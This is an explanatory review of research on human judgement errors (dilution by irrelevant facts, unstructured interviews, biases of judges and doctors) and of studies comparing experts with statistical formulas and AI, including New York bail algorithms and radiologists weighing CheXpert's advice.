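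Averaging probably isn't the whole explanation. Some of Tetlock and Boettger's participants received extra facts that pointed the same way as the study hours, for example that Robert found most of his courses boring. If people were averaging facts of similar strength, their predictions would have stayed about the same. Instead, the predictions became somewhat more extreme, mainly among people who expected to justify their answers.

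Nisbett and his colleagues thought people were judging by resemblance. A student who hardly studies resembles a student with bad grades, and a few details about plants and tennis weaken the resemblance. On this view, a detail that fits the stereotype should strengthen the resemblance, even if it predicts nothing. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart conclude from two experiments that this does happen.

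Having to give reasons made the effect stronger. Among participants who expected an interview about their predictions, the useless details cut the predictions' distance from the average from 0.62 to 0.11. These participants tried hard to find meaning in the details. One decided that Robert was cheerful because he was superficial, and another took his occasional sport as a sign that he was energetic. This is a concern for professions that rely on written reasons as a check on judgement, although a study of auditors found dilution whether or not they had to justify themselves.

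One reasonable objection to all these experiments is that people usually mention things in conversation because they matter, so a participant who hears about Robert's plants may assume that the experimenter had a reason for bringing them up. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (Igou and Bless, 2005) reported that dilution disappeared when participants had reason to doubt that the information was relevant. But *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (Kemmelmeier, 2007) reanalysed those data and found weak support for this explanation, if any. Tetlock and Boettger had also told their participants that they might not find the information useful, and dilution still occurred. The objection applies even less to a recruiter scrolling through a candidate's social media, where nobody has selected the facts for relevance.

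A more serious doubt is whether the judgement made with irrelevant details is the wrong one. In *A dilution effect without dilution*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments in which they could calculate the correct answer. People judged the mixture of useful and useless evidence fairly accurately, but they overrated the useful evidence when they saw it alone, perhaps because they assumed that the missing evidence would agree with it. If this is generally true, useless facts sometimes correct an exaggerated judgement.

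*Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) analysed fraud estimates from 108 graduate auditing students, 70 of whom already worked as auditors. They read three warning signs about a client company and estimated the chance of fraud. Some then read three favourable facts that had no bearing on fraud, and lowered their estimates by 25 percentage points on average. The drop was only 8 points among those who worked with natural frequencies (counts of companies), which also helped gynaecologists interpret mammograms.

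However, the auditors' first estimates were much too high. The researchers' Bayesian benchmark was about 8%, and the auditors who worked with probabilities started more than 50 points above it. The irrelevant good news therefore moved them towards the benchmark, though for a bad reason. Auditors can't rely on this effect, because irrelevant good news would also lower an estimate that was already correct, and managers who are hiding a fraud have good reason to supply it.

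### Unstructured interviews

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an overall impression. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested whether such interviews help students predict other students' grades for a semester. The students always knew the other person's earlier grades, which are a good predictor, and sometimes also interviewed that person. The correlation between predicted and actual grades (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one) was a little over 0.6 without an interview and about 0.3 with one.

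Some of the interviewees secretly used a random code to answer questions. The interviewers didn't notice, and felt they had got to know these people about as well as interviewers who heard honest answers did. Dana and his colleagues concluded that people can make sense of almost anything an interviewee says. When they described the options to other students, many preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

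The interviewers in this experiment were students, and few employers have a predictor as good as past grades are for future grades. But something similar happened at a medical school in Houston in 1979, when the Texas legislature made it admit 50 more students after it had finished selecting. The school took them from applicants it had interviewed and rejected. DeVaul and colleagues later found that these students did as well as their classmates, both academically and with patients. The interviews evidently added little to what the school could have learned from the applications.

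Interviews predict job performance better when they are structured, meaning that every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores each answer against a scale fixed in advance. Sackett and colleagues (2022) reviewed decades of research on hiring and estimated a correlation with later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. The fixed questions leave less room for irrelevant facts, such as a shared hobby, and scoring each answer separately makes it harder for one charming answer to affect the scores for the others. An unstructured interview is still somewhat better than nothing, but it does harm when an employer already has better evidence and lets a vivid impression displace it.

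### Round-number ages

The form in which people see a relevant fact can be irrelevant. Left-digit bias, for example, is the tendency to give too much weight to the first digit of a number. *Bias Training*, a National Affairs round-up of social science research, gives the example that people judge $3.00 to be a much greater cost than $2.99.

Doctors seem to do something similar with age. Olenski and colleagues (2020) compared American heart attack patients admitted to hospital in the two weeks before their 80th birthday with those admitted in the two weeks after it. Surgeons performed bypass operations on 7.0% of the younger group and 5.3% of the older one. Patients don't choose when to have a heart attack, so the two groups should have been nearly identical apart from the first digit of their age. Coussens (2018) found that emergency department doctors were about 10% more likely to test patients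 for heart disease just after their 40th birthday than just before it.

A doctor who thinks "over 40, so check the heart" is using a simple rule that may work well for most patients. It fails near the threshold because risk rises gradually with age, while treatment changes abruptly. Surgeons who treated patients of 79 and 80 differently can't have been right about both groups, but the difference alone doesn't show whether they operated on too many patients of 79 or too few of 80.

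### The last bad outcome

One patient's outcome can also affect how a doctor treats others. Warfarin prevents many of the strokes caused by atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. Choudhry and colleagues (2006) found that doctors' odds of prescribing warfarin to later patients fell by about a fifth after one of their patients bled while taking it, although the estimate was imprecise. When a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, the doctor's prescribing didn't change. Doctors may feel more responsible for harm from a drug they prescribed than for harm they could have prevented.

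One bad outcome is usually weak evidence. Suppose 40 of 2,000 patients in earlier trials had a serious bleed, which is 2%. Adding one more patient who bleeds raises the rate to 41 of 2,001, or 2.05%. That case gives a doctor who knows the trials almost no reason to prescribe differently, unless it revealed something new, such as a mistake in how the clinic monitors doses.

Ly (2021) found a related pattern among emergency doctors who had just diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, or blood clot in the lungs. Over the next ten days they tested about 15% more of their breathless patients for a clot than usual, but then the increase faded. This suggests that the case was fresh in their minds, because doctors who had learned something lasting about how common clots are would have kept testing more. It is less clear whether the extra tests were a mistake, since they would have briefly brought a doctor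 who normally tests too rarely closer to the right rate.

### Hungry judges

The most famous claim about irrelevant influences on judges, that they are harsher when hungry or tired, is also among the most disputed. Many people drew it from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), a study of 1,112 decisions by Israeli parole boards. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a break for food.

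The conclusion depends on the cases being similar throughout a session. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

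Glöckner (2016) pointed out that scheduling could also explain part of the decline. Granting a request took about seven minutes on average and refusing one took about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to finish the session with refusals, whether or not the judge is hungry. Glöckner's simulations showed that this kind of scheduling could produce a considerable part of the decline. The original analysis therefore probably overstated the effect of the break, though the simulations did not rule out a smaller effect.

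Evidence from other courts doesn't support a general rule that hunger makes judges harsh. Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) studied criminal cases in Pakistan and India during Ramadan, when the length of the daily fast varies with the season and latitude. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fast was longer. Ramadan also encourages mercy, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of hunger either.

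## What do records of past decisions reveal about experts' mistakes?

Experiments can show that a dice roll sways a lawyer, but they can't show how many mistakes professionals make in their ordinary work or the consequences of those mistakes. To find out, researchers enter the facts on file in past cases into a formula and compare its predictions with the experts' judgements and with what happened.

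### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl made famous the comparison between experts who combine cues in their heads (clinical prediction) and fixed formulas that combine them (statistical prediction). He found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as which students would fail and which parolees would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

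Grove and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison between experts and formulas with 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts clearly beat them in 6% to 16%. The formulas kept their advantage even over experienced experts. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when their information included an interview, much like the students who predicted people's grades less accurately after meeting them.

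An average advantage of 10% is modest, and many of the studies were close to a tie. More surprisingly, even a crude formula could compete with experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes put every cue on the same scale and added them with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes for three of the problems he discussed. The last column shows how a formula with statistically fitted weights did on new cases.

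| What was predicted | Human judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time and the fitted weights twice. The fitted weights probably did worse in those two cases because they partly reflected chance patterns, like the weights in the regression that lost to a simpler rule. People still had to choose the cues and know whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes thought experts were good at this but bad at combining the cues.

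Later work on criminal risk reached similar conclusions. *Psychological AI* describes a method called select-regress-and-round, which picks a few cues, estimates their weights and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. Jung and colleagues (2020) tested rules made this way in 22 domains and found that they rivalled complex models. For bail, the rules did substantially better than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older formulas, perhaps because a criminal file contains only a few simple cues, such as age and earlier offences.

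Dressel and Farid (2018) found that lay people were as accurate as statistical algorithms at predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told immediately after each prediction whether they had been right. Judges don't get immediate feedback either, though these participants were not judges.

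### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

The "model of the judge" in Dawes's table comes from an experiment by Lewis Goldberg (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged 861 patients using only the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' true diagnoses. On average, the formulas identified the true diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists they were modelled on.

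The copy can beat the original because it removes noise by always using the psychologist's average weights. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and the judge's actual judgements have a correlation of 0.8 with the model's. If the judge departs from the model for reasons unrelated to the outcome, then

judge's accuracy = model's accuracy × judge's consistency = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

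The judge's departures from the model can also reflect useful information, such as a cue that only the judge saw. In this example, the departures would need a correlation of about 0.17 with the outcome for the judge to be as accurate as the model. Goldberg's psychologists had only the questionnaire, so departing from the formula could help them only if they spotted patterns that a weighted sum misses. A courtroom judge sees more than the file and might do better.

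A model of a judge keeps the judge's biases, so if a psychologist always gives one scale too much weight, the model does too. It doesn't extract an expert's special wisdom either, since random weights did about as well as the models of the judges in two of Dawes's examples and better in the third. Applying the same weights every time seems to have mattered more than whose weights they were, as long as each cue counted in the right direction.

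### Two obstacles in real decisions

Real decisions are harder to grade than predictions made for a study. When a judge detains a defendant, for example, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An algorithm trained on released defendants may underestimate the risk of those the judge detained, because the judge may have noticed something worrying that isn't in the data.

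The other obstacle is omitted payoffs, which are aims that matter to the decision-maker but are missing from the researcher's measure of success. An algorithm that predicts missed court dates may appear to beat a judge who was also trying to prevent violence or keep a defendant from losing their job. The researcher would then mistake the judge's different goals for poor prediction.

Random assignment helps with selective labels. When cases reach judges more or less by chance, a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants, and the lenient judge's releases reveal what happens to some people whom the strict judge would have detained. Suppose each sees 1,000 defendants:

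- The lenient judge releases 900, and 90 of them miss court.
- The strict judge releases 800, and 72 of them miss court.
- An algorithm starts with the 900 people the lenient judge released and detains the 100 it considers riskiest. If 30 of those 100 missed court, the algorithm is left with 800 releases and 60 missed dates.

The algorithm releases the same share of people as the strict judge, with 12 fewer missed court dates, and the comparison uses only data from people who were actually released. The method can show what would have happened if judges had detained more people, but not if they had released more. It also assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at using information that isn't in the file.

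### Bail in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this method to about 758,000 bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Their algorithm built a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

Cass Sunstein reports in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023) that the judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm rated as the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were arrested again. The algorithm had therefore identified a high-risk group, though more than two in five of those released still came to court. Sunstein stresses that algorithms can do better than people across a large population even when they can't predict what any one person will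 do.

Strict judges detained extra defendants from across the range of risk, not just the riskiest. If they had used the algorithm to choose whom else to detain, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime with 48.2% as many extra detentions, or a 75.8% larger reduction with the same number.

The most quoted figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm replaces all the judges. Crime falls by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail falls by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked other outcomes that judges might care about. They found that rearrests, including those for violent crimes, fell too, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in detention.

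The judges' main identifiable mistake was giving too much weight to the current charge. They treated high-risk people as low-risk if the charge was minor, and low-risk people as high-risk if it was serious. For example, a judge might release a shoplifter who had missed several court dates and detain a first offender accused of robbery, even though the shoplifter was less likely to return to court. Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, calls this Current Offense Bias and compares it to availability bias, in which people overrate the likelihood of whatever comes easily to mind. The charge is hard to overlook because it is the reason for the hearing.

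Noise also contributed to the judges' mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, then used its predictions to decide whom to release. Like Goldberg's formulas, this algorithm did better than the judges it imitated. Whatever made a judge depart from the usual pattern, such as the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance, therefore seems to have added more error than information. Part of the gain probably came from averaging out disagreements among judges, since the algorithm learned from many of them.

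Defendants' appearance influences judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that a defendant's mugshot predicts whether the judge will detain them, even after controlling for race, skin colour and demographics. According to Sunstein, judges are more likely to release defendants who look well groomed or have wider or puffier faces. Judges give these features more weight than algorithms do.

### Testing for heart attacks

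Emergency doctors must decide whether to test patients who might be having a heart attack. They can order a stress test, which shows how the heart copes with exertion, or pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage. Finding a blockage can save the patient's life, but the tests are expensive and carry risks. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained an algorithm to estimate each patient's chance of a heart attack and compared its estimates with doctors' decisions about whom to test.

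The doctors tested many patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and those patients rarely benefited. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died. Money alone can't easily explain both errors. Profit from testing is a reason to test too many people and fear of the cost is a reason to test too few, but neither is a reason to test low-risk patients ahead of high-risk ones.

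A doctor might still have had a good reason to leave a high-risk patient untested, such as the patient being too frail for treatment or looking much healthier in person than their records suggested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer addressed this by comparing shifts on which doctors tested more readily with shifts on which they tested less. Patients don't choose a shift by how often its doctors test, so frail patients should turn up about equally often on both kinds. If doctors were already testing everyone who could benefit, patients on the high-testing shifts would do no better. But high-risk patients did better on those shifts, while low-risk patients gained little from the extra tests.

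This makes the evidence of under-testing stronger than it would be from just comparing doctors with an algorithm. It also deals with selective labels differently, because researchers can look for later heart attacks and deaths in all patients, while blockages are found only in patients who are tested.

The evidence on why the doctors erred is less firm, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer call it suggestive. The doctors seemed to judge risk from too few cues and to give too much weight to symptoms that stand out or seem typical of a heart attack, especially chest pain. If doctors are more likely to test a patient with chest pain than one without it who has the same overall risk, they are giving the pain too much weight. Chest pain does predict heart attacks, so ignoring it would make doctors' decisions worse. They need to give it less weight and other cues more.

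### Mistaken predictions or different values?

A defender of the New York judges could say that they detained people on serious charges because the harm may be greater if a robbery suspect disappears than if a shoplifter does. A judge might therefore tolerate less risk from the robbery suspect. The weight on the current charge would then reflect the judge's values, even if New York law didn't allow judges to consider those values.

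Ashesh Rambachan developed a test of whether any reasonable preference, combined with accurate predictions, could explain a judge's decisions (*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, 2024). The judge may be strict or lenient and may know things that are not in the file. But if two groups of defendants differ only in ways that should affect the predicted risk, the judge should not release riskier people from one group while detaining safer people from the other.

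In an invented example, a strict judge sees 1,000 defendants who have never missed a court date and releases 500, of whom 50 fail to return. A lenient judge sees 1,000 similar defendants and releases 900, of whom 120 fail to return. Even if all 100 people the lenient judge detained would have failed to return, that makes 220 of his 1,000 defendants. The strict judge's defendants were similar, so at most 220 of them would have failed to return if all had been released. Subtracting the 50 who did fail leaves at most 170 of the 500 he detained, or 34%.

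Suppose the strict judge also releases some people who have missed court before, and 40% of them fail to return. On average, the people he released from that group posed a 40% risk, while those he detained from the other group posed a risk of 34% or less. No single limit on acceptable risk could justify both choices, whatever he noticed in the courtroom.

Rambachan applied the test to judges in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. The mistakes were most apparent among defendants with very high or very low risk, whom these judges did not distinguish sharply enough. Greater concern about serious charges can't easily explain the result, because he allowed judges' tolerance of risk to depend on some of the defendant's characteristics, including whether the charge was a felony. He also found that replacing some of the judges' decisions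 with an algorithm's could improve outcomes, The Jerusalem Post reported.

The "at least 20%" figure is a minimum, so some of the other 80% of judges may also have predicted badly. The test identifies a judge's mistakes only when the released and detained groups differ more than any permitted explanation could account for. It can miss smaller mistakes, and it becomes weaker as researchers allow for more kinds of preference. Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates are larger partly because they rely on stronger assumptions about what judges want and about the people judges detained.

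### What the files leave out

When a judge makes a decision that no formula would have predicted, the reason may be noise or something the judge knew. The judge's notes can help show which. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the notes for 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, and a secured bond, which requires the defendant to pay or arrange a guarantee. They granted a personal bond in 17.5% of cases.

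For each magistrate, the researchers found every small decision tree that imitated the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one. For about 18% of all decisions, none of these trees matched what the magistrate decided. The share ranged from 2% to 33% for individual magistrates.

The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these puzzling decisions and found an explanation for each. Some were clerical errors, including a form on which someone had ticked the boxes for two incompatible kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew about charges or custody outside the county. One defendant had missed court because he was locked up elsewhere, so his absence was a poor sign that he would miss another date. In the remaining cases, the hearing revealed details that the database lacked. For example, of two men charged with assaulting a family member, the one who had slammed a car door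 on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, but the one who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby did not.

These notes are evidence that magistrates use real information that an algorithm would miss, but they don't prove that the information led to better decisions. A magistrate who departs from habit because of a bad mood will still write down a reason, and a reader looking for an explanation will often find one. The researchers also had no data on whether defendants came back to court, so they could describe how the magistrates decided but couldn't assess the quality of the decisions.

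After removing the unexplained decisions, Manchanda and colleagues found that a small decision tree could reproduce at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The match was this close partly because the removal took out the cases that small trees had failed to explain. For Judge 4, the best tree matched 66% of the original decisions, and a new tree matched about 92% of those left after the removal.

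The trees differed between magistrates. Age was important for all 21 and the number of earlier warrants for 19, while race was among the more important factors for 12. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for Judge 4 and Judge 9 gave opposite results in 94% of cases. In matched cases that looked similar on paper, a magistrate repeated their earlier decision 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

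Missing information could explain some of this disagreement, because two cases that look alike on paper may have looked different at the hearing. But missing information should also reduce a magistrate's agreement with their own earlier decisions. The gap between 76% and 55% therefore suggests real differences between magistrates. The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers removed decisions that didn't fit each magistrate's own pattern.

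The Texas records also contain a clear example of an omitted payoff. Magistrates often granted a personal bond to defendants whom the immigration authorities had asked the jail to hold. The magistrates expected those authorities to deal with these defendants, so a bond did not mean that the magistrate considered the defendant low-risk. An algorithm that treated every personal bond as a prediction of good behaviour would misclassify these decisions.

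### Why a simulated gain is not a real one

The 24.7% fall in crime in the New York simulation depends partly on guesses about people who stayed in jail. The records cover behavior after release only for defendants the judges let go, so when the algorithm releases someone the judges detained, researchers have to assume that the person would have behaved like released defendants with a similar file.

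Suppose the algorithm detains 100 people whom the judges released, and releases 100 whom the judges detained. Of the 100 it detains, 30 had missed court. The 100 it releases have a predicted risk of 10% based on their files, so the simulation shows 10 missed dates instead of 30, a gain of 20. If the judges had detained those 100 partly because of something that wasn't in the files, and their true risk was 25%, the gain would be only 5. Unrecorded information could therefore make the headline figures too high, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the comparison of lenient and strict judges avoids this problem and also favoured the algorithm.

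A simulation also assumes that nothing else changes. If a court adopted the algorithm, prosecutors might change the charges they bring, and the police might record different facts. Defendants arrested next year may differ from those whose cases trained the algorithm. If a court started sending text-message reminders, it could lower the risk of missing court more for forgetful defendants than for those who intend to flee, which would make the algorithm's old weights wrong.

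Most importantly, the algorithm makes the decisions in the simulations, while courts and hospitals usually give an algorithm's output to a person who can ignore it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions in the courts that adopted them. Those scores were also mostly simpler than the algorithm in the New York study, so these results do not show what that algorithm would have achieved if judges had followed it.

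## How do people weigh advice against their own judgement?

An algorithm that predicts better than doctors or judges helps only if it improves some of their decisions. That depends on how far people adjust their judgement towards advice, and whether they do so in the right cases. Most of the early research on this used human advisors.

### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an advisor's estimate and can revise the first answer. The participant is called the judge, but is usually a student or an online volunteer. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moved:

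weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, 0.5 that they moved halfway towards it, and 1 that they adopted it. In the earlier example of an injured person's care costs, the judge's estimate was £100,000 and the expert's was £160,000. The best combination was £148,000, which gives the expert's estimate a weight of 0.8. A judge who settled on £118,000 would have moved £18,000 of the £60,000 between the two estimates, a weight of only 0.3.

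*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The true average may be lower, because studies that found little use of advice seem to be missing from the published record. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average a little.

When judge and advisor are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5. The tendency to give advice too little weight relative to one's own opinion is called egocentric discounting. People listen more to advisors who sound competent. The average weight was 0.48 when participants had reason to think the advice was good, 0.37 when they knew nothing special about the advisor, and 0.32 when they had reason to think the advice was poor. But 0.48 is still too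 low if the advisor is better informed than the judge.

An average weight of 0.39 on advice does little harm if people apply that weight every time. When the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, a weight of w leaves (1 − w)² + w² of the judge's original squared error. Splitting the difference leaves 50%, and moving 39% of the way towards the advice leaves 52%. But many people don't move 39% of the way each time. In an invented example, a person who ignores the advice in 35% of cases and moves 60% of the way in the rest also has an average weight of 0.39, but is left with 69% of the original squared error.

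In practice, people respond to advice in a mixture of ways. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, sorted over 100,000 judgements from 49 studies by whether people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised between it and their own judgement. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. People seldom adopted the advice outright.

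### Why people favour their own view

One explanation for egocentric discounting is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's. Another is that they think they are better than other people at the task. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* compared these explanations and found that neither fully accounts for the behaviour. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining other people's estimates. They received the same feedback about accuracy in both tasks, so they evidently knew how to average but were less willing to do it when one of the estimates was their own.

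People also discount advice that is far from their own opinion. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, participants saw two, four or eight opinions and largely disregarded the distant ones. They judged distance from their own answer rather than from the middle of the group. Ignoring an opinion far from the rest of the group can be sensible, but someone who ignores opinions far from their own will dismiss the ones that could correct a bad first estimate. The participants still gained a good deal from the advice, though less than they could have.

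People may use advice better if they don't form their own opinion first. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* tested this with estimates of the calories in food, and found that people who suspended their own judgement used others' opinions less egocentrically and were more accurate. This approach is riskier for a doctor than for someone guessing calories, because the doctor's own examination may provide information that the advisor lacks.

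### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether people trust advice less when it comes from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to rely on its forecasts, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. They called this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They called this algorithm appreciation.

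The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and his colleagues studied what happens after people see an algorithm make errors, while the participants who showed appreciation had mostly seen none. An error is a poor reason to abandon an algorithm if the person who would replace it makes more. But people may expect a machine to be perfect and forgive a human forecaster for the same mistake.

People who show algorithm appreciation can still give an algorithm's advice too little weight. Someone who gives human advice a weight of 0.3 and an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 prefers the algorithm, but if the right weight is 0.8, they are still discounting its advice heavily.

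In research by Logg and her colleagues, professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This loss of accuracy shows that they discounted the advice too much, although experts often have good reason to give advice less weight because they know more to begin with.

Recent meta-analyses suggest that whether people prefer AI or a human depends more on the task than on any general attitude to machines. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which draws on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, argues that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer a human. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to favour AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. In an experiment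 described in *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), people chose a human advisor to identify the emotion on a face and an AI advisor to do arithmetic.

These preferences may not last. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 consumers and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). About 58% of people offered the human alternative responded more favourably than the average person offered AI. Responses varied with the kind of product and how researchers labelled the AI. Zehnle and her colleagues argue that the resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. If people judge AI by how capable it seems, studies done before capable chatbots existed are a weak guide to how people treat AI now.

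Most of this research is about which source people prefer, and most participants are lay people with no special information about the case. It can't show whether an expert who discounts an AI's advice is making a mistake. To judge that, researchers need to know what the expert believed before seeing the advice and what conclusion the expert's own information and the advice would justify together.

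### Radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured both in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. For each possible condition, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

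The experiment varied two kinds of extra information, which made four combinations:

| | Without the AI's predictions | With the AI's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Without clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| With clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each condition. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

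Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three ways. Most radiologists saw each patient once, under one of the four combinations. A group of 33 in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients under all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they would forget the earlier readings. Another 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed.

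Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York. The radiologists assessed every patient, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a patient with the condition above one without it, was 0.85. Optimally combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's would have raised this to 0.88. But the AI's lead depends partly on using the panel as the standard. When the researchers instead judged everyone against the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists.

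Giving radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although they did take them into account. The gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, and they took about 4% longer per patient. Giving them the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use information that the AI lacked.

The average effect combines gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. Likewise, the AI improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced that of radiologists who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not do worse, on average, in any of these groups, because they could always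 ignore an uninformative prediction.

### A model of how radiologists combine evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a model based on log-odds, the scale on which independent evidence adds up. A radiologist who follows the Bayesian benchmark starts with the log-odds from her own reading and adds the AI's log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how much more common the AI's result is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. The model lets the radiologist give each part too much or too little weight:

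reported log-odds = b × (AI's log-likelihood ratio) + d × (own log-odds)

In the Bayesian benchmark, b and d are both 1. The researchers use the term automation neglect when b is smaller than d, meaning the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading, and automation bias when b is larger than d, meaning she gives it too much.

The second possible mistake is in the log-likelihood ratio. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so her opinion already reflects much of what the AI detects. The correct ratio counts only what the AI's result adds to that opinion. Signal dependence neglect means treating the result as if it came from an independent source, which makes the ratio the AI's log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate.

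To tell these mistakes apart, the researchers used patients whom the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI. They estimated what the two readings together should have implied, then tested which version of the model best predicted what the radiologists reported. In the best version, radiologists treated the AI as a separate source, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

These numbers can be tried on two invented patients. Suppose the base rate of a condition is 20%, which is −1.39 in log-odds.

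For the first patient, the radiologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 50%. The AI's log-odds are 0, so its apparent contribution is 0 − (−1.39) = 1.39. The model predicts

0.26 × 1.39 + 0.88 × (−1.39) = −0.86

which is a probability of about 30%. Whether this is too high or too low depends on why the AI's estimate is 50%. Suppose it reflects a shadow that the radiologist has also seen, and that she has correctly recognised as an old scar. The AI then adds nothing new, and the right answer is still 20%. If the AI had detected something entirely separate, the right answer would be 50%.

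For the second patient, the radiologist's estimate is 40% (−0.41) and the AI's is 5% (−2.94). The AI's apparent contribution is −2.94 + 1.39 = −1.56, and the model predicts

0.26 × (−1.56) + 0.88 × (−0.41) = −0.76

or about 32%. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, the right answer would be about 12%.

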